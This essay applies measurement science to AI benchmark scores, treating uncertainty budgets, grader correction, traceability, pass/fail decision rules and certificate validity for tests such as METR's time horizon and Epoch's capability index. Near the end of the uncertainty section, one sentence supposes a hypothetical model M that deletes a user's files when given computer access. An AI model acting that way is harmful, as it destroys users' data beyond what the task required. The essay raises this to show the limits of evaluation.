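AITE began with three tests and results for one example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots, 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on video frames that may show a public emergency. Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. NIST's *AITE Test Results* explains that in the quantum dot test, a model receives part of a measurement plot and gives the probabilities that this part shows two dots, one dot or none. NIST scores these probabilities by their mean squared error from labels that experts assigned.

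This project is the closest of the three to a traditional reference. One body keeps the items, gives each set a version number and scores every model in the same way. But the traceability chain ends at the labels of experts, who can disagree about a blurred plot. An interval that reflects only the number of trials would not include that uncertainty.

NIST's name alone does not make the results traceable, and Possolo and colleagues treat "traceable to NIST" as shorthand at best. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. For now, an AITE score is a careful measurement of a model on one dataset. It might serve as a reference for other tests of the same skill once someone has compared those tests with it.

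#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have scores on all the same benchmarks, so the ECI has to link the benchmarks. Suppose model A has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3. Their scores on benchmark 2 show which model is stronger and by how much. If B scores lower on benchmark 3 than on benchmark 2, benchmark 3 is probably harder. With enough such overlaps, a statistical fit can place every model and benchmark on one scale.

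Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model with capability C should get this score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The expected score is 50% when the model's capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

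The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch has to choose where the numbers start and how large a point is. It does this with two models, much as the old Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. If c is a model's position in the raw fit, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁),

where c₁ is the raw position of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and c₂ that of GPT-5. These two models have no uncertainty on the final scale because Epoch has defined their values, as WHO defined its 250 units. The doubt about them passes to all the other models. For a model at 170, for instance, raising the raw gap between the two anchors by 5% would lower the result by almost 2 points. Epoch repeats the conversion for each plausible set of raw values, so its intervals allow for this.

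Unlike the freezing point of water, a model's ECI value can shift slightly without being retested, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. Epoch may also revisit the two anchors. An ECI value on a certificate would therefore need the date of the fit. It would also need the name of the index, since other scales built with the same method have different starting points. For example, *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, puts the model Kimi K2.7 at zero.

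The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledge that it cannot and say they chose a single number for simplicity. Their fit predicted most benchmark scores reasonably well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch also treats the scale as linear, so a 10-point difference should represent the same difference in capability anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these intervals comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection seems right. The ECI is good evidence about which of two models is generally stronger, but weaker evidence that one improvement was twice as large as another.

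#### METR's time horizon

METR's scale appears to avoid arbitrary units altogether, because its results are in hours. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates the time. Each model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR (2026) fits a curve that amounts to

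P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the "50% time horizon".

A stopwatch can be traceable to the SI second, but the doubt about the result comes from who did the work, how well they knew the project and which tasks METR chose. As with neutrophils, the unit is familiar but the SI doesn't define what to count. METR compares its contractors to new hires, who would probably need longer than somebody who already knows the code.

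The assigned times are also very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. A four-hour task could easily be labeled as one hour or twelve. The published intervals leave out this uncertainty, which would be a large entry in a laboratory's uncertainty budget. METR roughly calculated that correcting for the uncertainty might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

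The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for strictly better results. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. An owner would return a balance that showed less weight after a gram was added. METR tried many other curves and found that most gave shorter horizons for recent models, though the results of reasonable choices generally stayed within the published interval. The scale can still show a doubling over several months, but it can't support a claim that one leading model is 20% ahead of another.

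#### A catalogue without a reference

NIST also has a separate project, the Metrology Center, which catalogues metrics and test methods with a short definition and references for each. NIST states that a listing does not imply endorsement, validation or a judgement of suitability. Anyone can propose an entry in about half an hour, and reviewers discuss it in public.

One entry is "compliance rate", the percentage of prompts with which a model complies. The definition does not specify which prompts to use, so two laboratories could both apply it correctly and get 2% and 40% for the same checkpoint. The catalogue helps people choose a kind of measurement and name it consistently, but it contains no object or procedure to check the result against.

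NIST's August draft framework takes testers further from a common reference. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says organisations would build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This may well be the best way to find out whether a system suits a particular job, but organisations using different tests would have no basis for comparing results unless the tests shared some items or were run on some of the same models.

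### A reference checkpoint

Sharing a model may be the cheapest way to trace a score to a reference. Suppose several laboratories have run a public checkpoint on the same 1,000 questions and agreed that its score is 0.620. A new laboratory runs it in its own harness and gets 0.605, then tests a second model and gets 0.700. Adding the 0.015 difference would correct the second score to 0.715, but only if the harness lowers both models' scores by the same amount.

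With a balance, this would be sound. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025) describes a simple balance whose reading x is

x = M + O + E,

where M is the mass, O is a fixed offset and E is random error. If a standard of exactly 1.000 kg reads 1.003 kg, the offset is about 0.003 kg, and the laboratory can subtract it from later readings. This works because the offset belongs to the balance and stays the same whatever lies on the pan. Real balances are not always so simple, so a careful laboratory checks them with more than one mass.

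A harness may have a different offset for each model. In the invented cases below, the reference checkpoint always loses 15 correct answers out of 1,000, but the effect on the second model depends on the cause.

| Why the reference checkpoint lost 15 answers | Effect on the second model | Correct score for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| The harness cuts off long answers | It reasons at greater length and loses 60 answers | 0.760 |
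| The harness rejects "1,000" and accepts only "1000" | It never writes commas and loses nothing | 0.700 |
| The laboratory's copy of the key has 15 errors | It knew 9 of those answers and loses 9 | 0.709 |

None of these corrections gives 0.715. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the gap might also be chance, in which case there would be nothing to correct. Adding a constant can even produce an impossible score, since 0.995 would become 1.010.

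On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores with the standard and adapted harnesses was more than twice as large at the low reasoning setting as at the highest. Since this offset changed even though the weights were the same, nobody should expect it to carry over from one model to another.

The 0.015 gap is still useful as a warning. The laboratory should repeat the run to see whether the gap persists, then read the answers it marked wrong. If it finds a fault such as the comma rule, it can repair the harness and test both models again. The owner of a thermometer often can't remove the instrument's error and has to correct for it instead.

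Several reference checkpoints would be better than one. They should come from different developers, cover a range of scores, and include both models that write short answers and models that reason at length. If they all score 0.015 too low, adding 0.015 to the score of a similar model is much easier to defend. This is again a test of commutability, because a reference checkpoint is useful only if it reacts to faults in a harness as other models do. For example, a harness that cuts off long answers would affect the scores of newer models that write them, but not the score of an older model that writes short ones.

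### How references wear out

NIST's certificates for reference materials, such as sealed bottles of serum, give an expiry date. Benchmarks rarely have one, even though they also deteriorate, often faster than the serum does.

Test questions can leak. Once a question and its answer get into a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. That question is then no longer commutable for that model, although it may still be fine for others. Keeping the questions private helps, but a tester who runs a model on someone else's computers has to send the questions there. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it therefore uses only providers that keep no data.

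Leaks are hard to prove from scores. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR recalculated its results without them. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A leak probably didn't cause this drop. Almost all of it came from a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, and the model is strong at such work generally. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The comparison could not show whether there was a leak because the public tasks were of a different kind from most of the private ones. If a benchmark's makers split one pool of items at random and publish only half, a gap between the halves is much better evidence of a leak.

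Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of 500 answers in the key are wrong. A model that gets everything right scores 98%, and one that repeats the key's mistakes can score 100%. This hardly affects comparisons among models near 60%, but it may decide the ranking among models near 98%. The errors in METR's human times have a similar effect at the top of its scale. The longest times assigned to tasks are likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. When METR capped all times at 8 hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%.

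A test can also saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Under the ECI formula, a rise from 145 to 150 on the index should add 24 percentage points to a model's ARC-AGI score. A rise from 170 to 175 should add only about 0.4 points, from 99.4% to 99.8%, and a few errors in the answer key would hide that gain.

Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, but METR's new task set neared saturation sooner. METR enlarged the set in January 2026 to about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) already described it as nearly saturated in the progress report for February. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

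METR has since changed the reference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Such tasks leave more room for improvement, but people now have to decide what counts as success, so disagreement between judges becomes part of the uncertainty.

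Changing a reference doesn't have to break the chain if somebody measures the same things with the old and the new one, as WHO's laboratories do with their ampoules. For a benchmark, this means running the same checkpoints on both versions while their scores on the old one still differ. Once every strong model scores 99% on the old version, testers can no longer use it to work out how those models' scores on the new one should line up. Testers also need access to older checkpoints even after the developer withdraws them, because a withdrawn model may be the only link between two versions of a scale.

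## Stating the uncertainty of a score and deciding pass or fail

Every link in a traceability chain adds uncertainty, so whoever signs a certificate needs a way to combine the uncertainties. Laboratories use the method in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), which metrologists call the GUM. Its core text is older than the 2023 introduction. In the late 1970s, the BIPM asked national laboratories how they stated uncertainty. Almost all of the 21 that had replied by early 1979 wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed on which one.

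AI testers have not got that far. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists identifying and quantifying uncertainty among the field's open questions. Even so, most of the GUM's method works for a model's score.

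### How a laboratory adds up uncertainty

The laboratory lists everything that could make its result differ from the measurand. It assigns a standard uncertainty to each item, combines these uncertainties into one figure, and expands that figure into an interval.

A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations. If n independent readings have a standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty of their average is

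u = s / √n.

A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as another laboratory's certificate, a maker's specification or experience. Suppose the laboratory knows only that the true value lies within a distance a of its best estimate, and has no reason to prefer any part of that range. Then

u = a / √3.

The labels Type A and Type B describe where a figure came from, not whether the effect is random or systematic. A Type B figure can be as reliable as a Type A one, because the standard deviation of ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, and an experienced technician's estimate may well be less uncertain.

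Next, the laboratory combines the sources. If the result changes by c₁ for each unit of change in the first input, by c₂ for the second and so on, and the errors are unrelated, the combined standard uncertainty u_c follows from

u_c² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + …

If the errors of two inputs have correlation r, the sum gains the term 2c₁c₂u₁u₂r. The expanded uncertainty is U = k × u_c, usually with k = 2.

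The invented laboratory that certified a thermometer with u = 0.1 °C could have calculated that figure from three sources of uncertainty. Its reference thermometer came with U = 0.12 °C at k = 2, so u = 0.060 °C. The water around the two probes might differ by up to 0.10 °C, which gives 0.10 / √3 = 0.058 °C. Nine readings with a standard deviation of 0.17 °C give 0.17 / √9 = 0.057 °C. The combined uncertainty is √(0.060² + 0.058² + 0.057²) = 0.10 °C. Small sources hardly matter because each value is squared, so a fourth source of 0.01 °C would add only about 0.0005 °C to the total.

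### The choice of questions

A hypothetical checkpoint, M, scores 0.840 on 1,000 questions. The questions come in 200 groups of five, with each group about one passage, and an AI grader marks the written answers. The measurand is the share of all such questions that M would answer correctly.

Another 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different score. If the questions were unrelated to one another, the standard uncertainty from this source would be

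u = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.840 × 0.160 / 1,000) = 0.0116,

where p is the score and n the number of questions. Most published error bars on benchmark scores, where there are any, come from this formula. It fails near 0 and 1. A model that made no mistakes at all would get an uncertainty of zero.

The formula also assumes that the tester wants to measure performance beyond these 1,000 questions. CAISI's guidance on this subject, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* summarises the guidance. The usual formula's interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. On the same data, two models may differ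 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

A buyer nearly always wants generalised accuracy, since the buyer's customers won't ask exactly those 1,000 questions. But the wider population of questions is often poorly defined. Benchmark makers usually collect the questions they can get instead of drawing them at random, so even the correct formula assumes random sampling for convenience.

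M's questions are not unrelated, either. If M misunderstands a passage, it will probably get several of the five questions about it wrong. When questions come in groups of m and the scores within a group have a correlation ρ, the uncertainty grows to

u = 0.0116 × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 0.0116 × √(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.0172.

Because they are grouped, M's 1,000 questions contain about as much information as 455 unrelated ones. Translations of one question into several languages also form a group, as do variants of one programming task. Survey statisticians had corrected for such grouping for decades before Miller brought the correction to tests of language models in 2024. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites Miller as a strong precedent for reporting statistical uncertainty in these tests. A certificate should describe how the questions are grouped, because readers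 can't make the correction from the total score alone.

### Running the same test again

The same checkpoint can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Testers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word, to zero. The model then always takes the likeliest word. Even so, the answers may not be identical, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns. (The Network joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.)

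The cause is that computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. A provider's servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two candidate words are almost tied, that small difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

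Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this sort of variation affects rankings. They tested four small open models of similar size in 50 rounds with matched settings. For each pair, they calculated how often a single run would rank the models in the opposite order to their average scores. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, this happened 40% of the time for two models whose averages differed by 0.1 percentage points, close to the 50% expected by chance. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the rate ranged from 10% to 42% depending on the pair.

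A buyer has little reason to care about a 0.1-point difference between two models. The result matters more for leaderboards and contracts that rank models by gaps this small. Larger models might also be steadier than the small ones tested in this experiment.

M's budget doesn't need a separate line for this variation, because the simple uncertainty of 0.0116 already includes it. For M, p(1 − p) is 0.1344, which is the sum of the variance from differences between questions and the variance from M's inconsistency on each question. Suppose these are 0.0944 and 0.0400. If the tester ran every question ten times and averaged the results, only the second variance would shrink, to 0.0040. The simple uncertainty would fall from 0.0116 to 0.0099, a small reduction for ten times the computation. The reduction would be large for benchmark accuracy, whose uncertainty would be only 0.002 because differences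 between questions don't contribute to it.

Repeated runs help show what kind of weakness a model has. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, and accuracy varied more between questions. A user could learn which table problems to avoid giving such a model, but its mistakes in logic would be harder to predict.

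### When a model marks the answers

M's 0.840 is already a corrected figure. The AI grader accepted 831 of the 1,000 answers, but it makes mistakes in both directions. If θ is the true share of correct answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then Fiedler gives the share g that the grader will accept as

g = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

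To find q₁ and q₀, people have to mark a sample of answers. Suppose they marked 400 of M's other answers and judged 336 correct and 64 wrong. The grader had accepted about 98% of the correct ones and rejected about 95% of the wrong ones. Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (g + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = (0.831 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.840.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Some uncertainty remains after the correction. The grader's chance mistakes on the 1,000 answers contribute 0.0053, and the small size of the human sample contributes 0.0069 through q₁ and 0.0047 through q₀. The root sum of squares of these three contributions is 0.010, which is the grader's line in M's budget.

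The denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. M's grader has a J of 0.93, but many graders have a far lower J, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error. Fiedler used Mistral Large to compare two models by grading their answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, where the 95% interval included zero, so it was close to useless for grading Gemma's answers.

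Marking answers by hand is expensive, so testers are tempted to measure q₁ and q₀ once and use them for every model. Fiedler shows that this can make a comparison worse than no correction at all. In the study's most severe case, the "corrected" result favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence. An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human marks and uses the grader only to adjust them:

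θ = h + λ(g − g_h).

Here h is the share of the sample that people accepted, g_h is the share of the same sample that the grader accepted, and λ is a weight that depends on how useful the grader is. In Fiedler's simulations, 95% intervals from this method contained the true difference about 95% of the time. The method needs human marks for each model, so the testers lose the saving that tempted them.

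Many researchers instead report that their grader agrees well with people, then use its raw scores. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". This is probably because such a grader adds very little noise, so even a slight preference for one model's style looks like a significant difference. High agreement is still useful, but it can't replace the correction.

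### What the harness specification leaves open

No certificate specifies every detail of the harness. M's certificate might fix the wording of the questions and the number of attempts, but not the company whose servers run the model or the time limit for an answer. The GUM counts an incomplete definition of the measurand as a separate source of uncertainty. If a certificate did fix every detail, differences between harnesses would add no uncertainty, because a different harness would measure a different quantity.

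The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which provider serves it. Causes include coarser numerical formats, faults in the serving software and a misconfigured chat template. The Network advises testers to compare a trial run with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. It gives no typical size for the effect, so each tester has to determine it.

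M's tester tries several set-ups that the specification allows and judges that none would move the score by more than 0.021. This is a Type B evaluation, with u = 0.021 / √3 = 0.012.

If a tester tunes the harness's prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high, and no error bar corrects for this. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. If M's tester had kept 250 of the 1,000 questions for the final test, the uncertainty from the choice of questions would have doubled to 0.034. The Network adds that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, so a tester with a large set of questions can keep most of them for the final test.

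The Network's guidance builds on CAISI's draft on such tests, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### The budget for M

| Source | How the tester evaluated it | u |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions and variation between runs | Type A: 1,000 scores in groups of five | 0.0172 |
| AI grader | Type A: comparison with 400 human marks | 0.010 |
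| Details of the harness left open | Type B: judgement after trying permitted set-ups | 0.012 |

Each source shifts the score directly, so every c is 1. If the errors are unrelated,

u_c = √(0.0172² + 0.010² + 0.012²) = 0.0232

and, with k = 2, U = 0.046. The certificate would state M's score as 0.840 ± 0.046, or 0.794 to 0.886. The simple formula would have given ± 0.023, an interval half as wide.

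The budget also shows where more work would reduce the uncertainty. With 1,000 unrelated questions instead of 200 groups of five, U would be 0.039. Even with unlimited questions, it would not fall below 0.029. The grader's random errors would average out, but the uncertainty from the small human sample and the harness would remain. A score from a test of 100,000 questions may therefore have a very small standard error but a much larger real uncertainty.

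### Pass, fail or undecided

Suppose a buyer requires a score of at least 0.80. M scored 0.840, but the lower end of its interval is 0.794. Someone has to decide how to treat an interval that extends below the required score, preferably before seeing the result.

*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the worldwide association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes the settled practices laboratories use to decide pass or fail when a measurement is uncertain. The customer's requirement is the tolerance limit, here 0.80. The laboratory sets a stricter acceptance limit, and the distance between the two limits is the guard band. An item passes if its measured value meets the acceptance limit. A wider guard band lowers the risk of false acceptance, which means passing an item that does not meet the requirement.

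| Decision rule | Lowest score that passes | Greatest risk of false acceptance | Result for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 0.800 | 50% | Pass |
| Guard band of 0.83 U | 0.839 | 5% | Narrow pass |
| Guard band of U | 0.846 | 2.5% | Undecided |

The guard band of 0.83 U gives a one-sided 95% rule, because 95% of a normal distribution lies above a point 1.645 standard deviations below its centre, and 1.645 u is about 0.83 U. M passes, but it would have failed if the grader had accepted 829 answers instead of 831. With a guard band of U, M falls between the two limits. ILAC calls this a "conditional pass" when the parties have agreed on a rule with more than two outcomes. Under a pass-or-fail rule with the same guard band, M would fail.

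All of these verdicts are consistent with the same measurement. There is about a 4% chance that M's true score is below 0.80, which is acceptable under a 5% rule but too high under a 2.5% rule. The international standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, therefore requires the laboratory and the customer to agree on the rule beforehand, unless the specification already contains one. If the rule were chosen afterward, a developer could look at the score and pick a rule that M passes.

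Testers also have an incentive to leave lines out of the uncertainty budget. A tester who used only the simple standard error of 0.0116 would set a guard band of 0.023, and M would comfortably pass at 0.823. A tester who also included the groups, the grader and the harness would have to report M's result as undecided. The World Anti-Doping Agency removes this incentive by fixing one guard band for each substance, based on the largest uncertainty it accepts from any laboratory, so a laboratory gains nothing by claiming to be more precise than it is. Other regulators limit the uncertainty itself. For example, tests of some flow meters must have an expanded uncertainty below a fifth of the permitted error. Either approach could work for AI, but somebody would first have to establish what uncertainty a competent tester can achieve.

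The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. Police who measure a car's speed need to be almost certain that the car was over the speed limit, so they give the driver the benefit of the doubt. A regulator might do the same before fining a developer, but would probably count the doubt against the developer when deciding whether to allow the release of a model with a possibly dangerous skill.

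ILAC lets the recipient of the verdict choose the decision rule, and the recipient also takes the risk of a wrong verdict. That is reasonable for a factory that orders a calibrated gauge. The argument for letting the customer choose is much weaker for an AI model, because the developer may commission the test and choose the rule while other people bear the consequences of a false pass.

### A published certificate with an interval

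*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) works out a certificate of this kind. It combines three measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1: accuracy, robustness (how little the predictions change when the inputs are disturbed) and explainability (how far the predictions depend on declared features). All three come from the same test cases, so an unusually easy set of cases can raise them together. Combining their uncertainties as if they were unrelated would therefore be wrong.

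They estimate the correlations with a paired bootstrap. From 300 test cases, a computer draws 300 at random, putting each case back after drawing it, so some cases appear twice and others not at all. It calculates all three measures on that one draw, then repeats the procedure 2,000 times. The spread of each measure over the 2,000 draws gives its uncertainty, and the extent to which the measures rise and fall together gives the correlations. (Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, but this test is larger.)

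Their worked example is a simulated AI agent that acts on someone's behalf. One check decides whether the agent may take an action, and another examines afterwards whether the action matched the permission. They simulated 1,000 episodes, about half of them with deliberate faults. For each check, they trained a simple statistical model on 700 episodes and tested it on the remaining 300. The two checks scored 0.937 and 0.862, which multiply to a combined score of 0.808.

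The errors of the two checks had a correlation of 0.31, and the 95% interval for the combined score was 0.768 to 0.847. Assuming independence would have given an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% too narrow, for the same reason as with M's groups of five. For m equally uncertain parts with an average correlation ρ, the true interval is wider than the one that assumes independence by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With two parts and a correlation of 0.31, that factor would be about 1.15. The actual factor was 1.12 because one check was more uncertain than the other.

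The 11% is not a general rule. Correlations can also be negative, and then assuming independence makes the interval too wide. This was true for most of the scores Sokolov and colleagues calculated from a well-known set of German credit records, but the excess width was never more than about 3%. In simulations where they knew the true value, intervals that ignored correlations contained it from 80% to almost 100% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The paired intervals contained it 94% to 97% of the time.

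A buyer can compare two models more precisely if both were tested on the same questions. An easy set of questions raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect. Suppose M and a rival each have an uncertainty of 0.0172 from the choice of questions. If their errors on those questions have a correlation of 0.6, the uncertainty of the difference from this source is 0.0154, whereas a buyer working from two separate certificates would calculate 0.0243. A certificate that supports comparisons should therefore include the score for each question.

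The certificate of Sokolov and colleagues has these fields.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Object and test | Model, version of the underlying software, dataset, description of the test sample |
| Result | The component measures, their covariance, the combined score and its interval |
| Method | Bootstrap settings, random seed, kind of disturbance used to test robustness |
| Validity | Date of issue, recalibrate-by date, digital signature |

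It also records the narrower interval, so a reader can see which decisions would change under the assumption of independence. Its decision rule has three outcomes. With a threshold of 0.75, the whole interval is above the threshold, so the action may go ahead. With a threshold of 0.80, the threshold falls inside the interval, so the decision goes to someone with more authority.

This is the closest published match to a calibration certificate, but it lacks a line for the reference, so nobody could relate the 0.808 to another laboratory's result. The interval also covers only the choice of test cases and the random part of the disturbance. It does not include differences between harnesses, and for a language model it would also need to include the grader. The recalibrate-by date in the example is ninety days after issue, which is not based on any of the calculations.

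### What no budget contains

Sokolov and colleagues also changed how they disturbed the inputs, from swapping the highest and lowest values of each feature to adding random noise. The combined scores for the agent's two checks then rose by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of their own intervals. Both procedures are reasonable tests of "robustness", and each interval is correct for its own procedure, but a reader who took either interval as the uncertainty of the model's robustness in general would be badly misled.

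The uncertainty budget doesn't include errors in the definition of the measurand. The harness line in M's budget covers set-ups that the tester considers equally acceptable, so the tester could try them and see how far the score moved. There is no similar range to try when the test measures the wrong thing. If a law firm buys M to read contracts and the 1,000 questions are about encyclopedia articles, the ± 0.046 is accurate only for encyclopedia articles. The firm can't work out how much to widen it for contracts without testing M on contracts.

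The GUM also acknowledges that its method does not account for blunders, such as loading the wrong answer key, or for systematic effects that nobody has recognised. Some known effects do not fit a symmetric interval. For instance, weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is.

An uncertainty budget also has no entry for failures that nobody tested for. M answered questions about passages of text, but it might also delete a user's files when given access to a computer. Asking more questions about passages would make the 0.840 more precise, but it wouldn't make testers any more likely to discover that M deletes files.

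## How long a certificate stays valid

The hypothetical checkpoint M's score of 0.840 ± 0.046 describes M on the day of the test. Someone who reads the certificate eight months later needs to know whether the score still applies. Owners of thermometers and pressure gauges have the same problem, and they deal with it by recalibrating periodically.

### How laboratories choose an interval

The usual guidance comes from ILAC and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that harmonises rules for measuring instruments. According to their *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), the Spanish translation of the current guide, recalibration gives a new estimate of the instrument's error, supports the uncertainty that the laboratory claims, and shows whether the instrument has changed since its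 last calibration. If it has, every result since then is in doubt, so a longer interval saves money but puts more past work at risk.

The laboratory chooses the first interval by judging risks. It considers how accurate its results must be, how quickly such instruments wear, how harsh the conditions are and what others have published about similar devices. It then adjusts the interval as results come in. ILAC and OIML advise against a fixed interval unless a standard or a similar document prescribes one.

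The simplest way to adjust the interval is the "staircase" method. The previous edition of ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) gives an example in which the laboratory extends the interval if the error is within 80% of the permitted maximum and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. Suppose a thermometer is calibrated every twelve months and has a maximum permitted error of 1 °C. The owner might extend the interval to eighteen months if the error is 0.3 °C, or shorten it to six if the error is 1.1 °C.

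With a control chart, the laboratory uses more of the history. It plots successive results against time and calculates their scatter and drift. If the thermometer's error was 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 °C in three yearly calibrations, its reading is drifting by 0.1 °C a year and should reach the limit in another five years. A careful owner would recalibrate well before then, because each result is uncertain and the drift could speed up.

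Some instruments, such as thermocouples used at extreme temperatures, wear out through use, so their owners count hours of use instead of months. Owners of many identical instruments can also pool their calibration results and analyse them statistically.

Another method uses quick checks between full calibrations. At least once a day, the user tests a few critical properties of the instrument with a portable device, which the guide calls a "black box". The instrument goes back to the laboratory only if it fails this test. But it may have a fault that the black box doesn't test for, and the black box itself may change.

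### Weights do not wear

JCGM's *instrumental drift* defines drift as a continuous or incremental change in an indication caused by changes in the instrument's own properties. The definition excludes changes in the quantity being measured and in any recognised outside influence, such as room temperature.

A file of weights does not drift as an instrument does. An exact copy contains the same numbers after ten years and a billion requests, so there is no reason to count hours of use. The staircase method would keep extending the interval, and a control chart would show only scatter. ILAC and OIML note that control charts do not suit equipment without drift.

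Strictly speaking, M's certificate doesn't expire, because it will always be true that M scored 0.840 in a particular harness on a particular day. Anyone who has kept the weights and the harness can repeat the test. But a reader may also conclude from the certificate that the system in use today would get about the same score, and that conclusion can go out of date.

When people say a language model has "drifted", they often mean something other than a change in a fixed checkpoint. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when testers repeated the exam several months later. Without a repeat on the same day, nobody can tell how much of this was ordinary variation between runs. The best-known study, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), reported large changes in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 between March and June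 of that year. It compared different versions of each model released under the same product name, so its results don't show that a fixed checkpoint changes.

### What changes around the weights

#### Servers, prompts and tools

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that ran the models, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports.

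| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a different length of input | 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted answers | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| An error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, disturbed the choice of words | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

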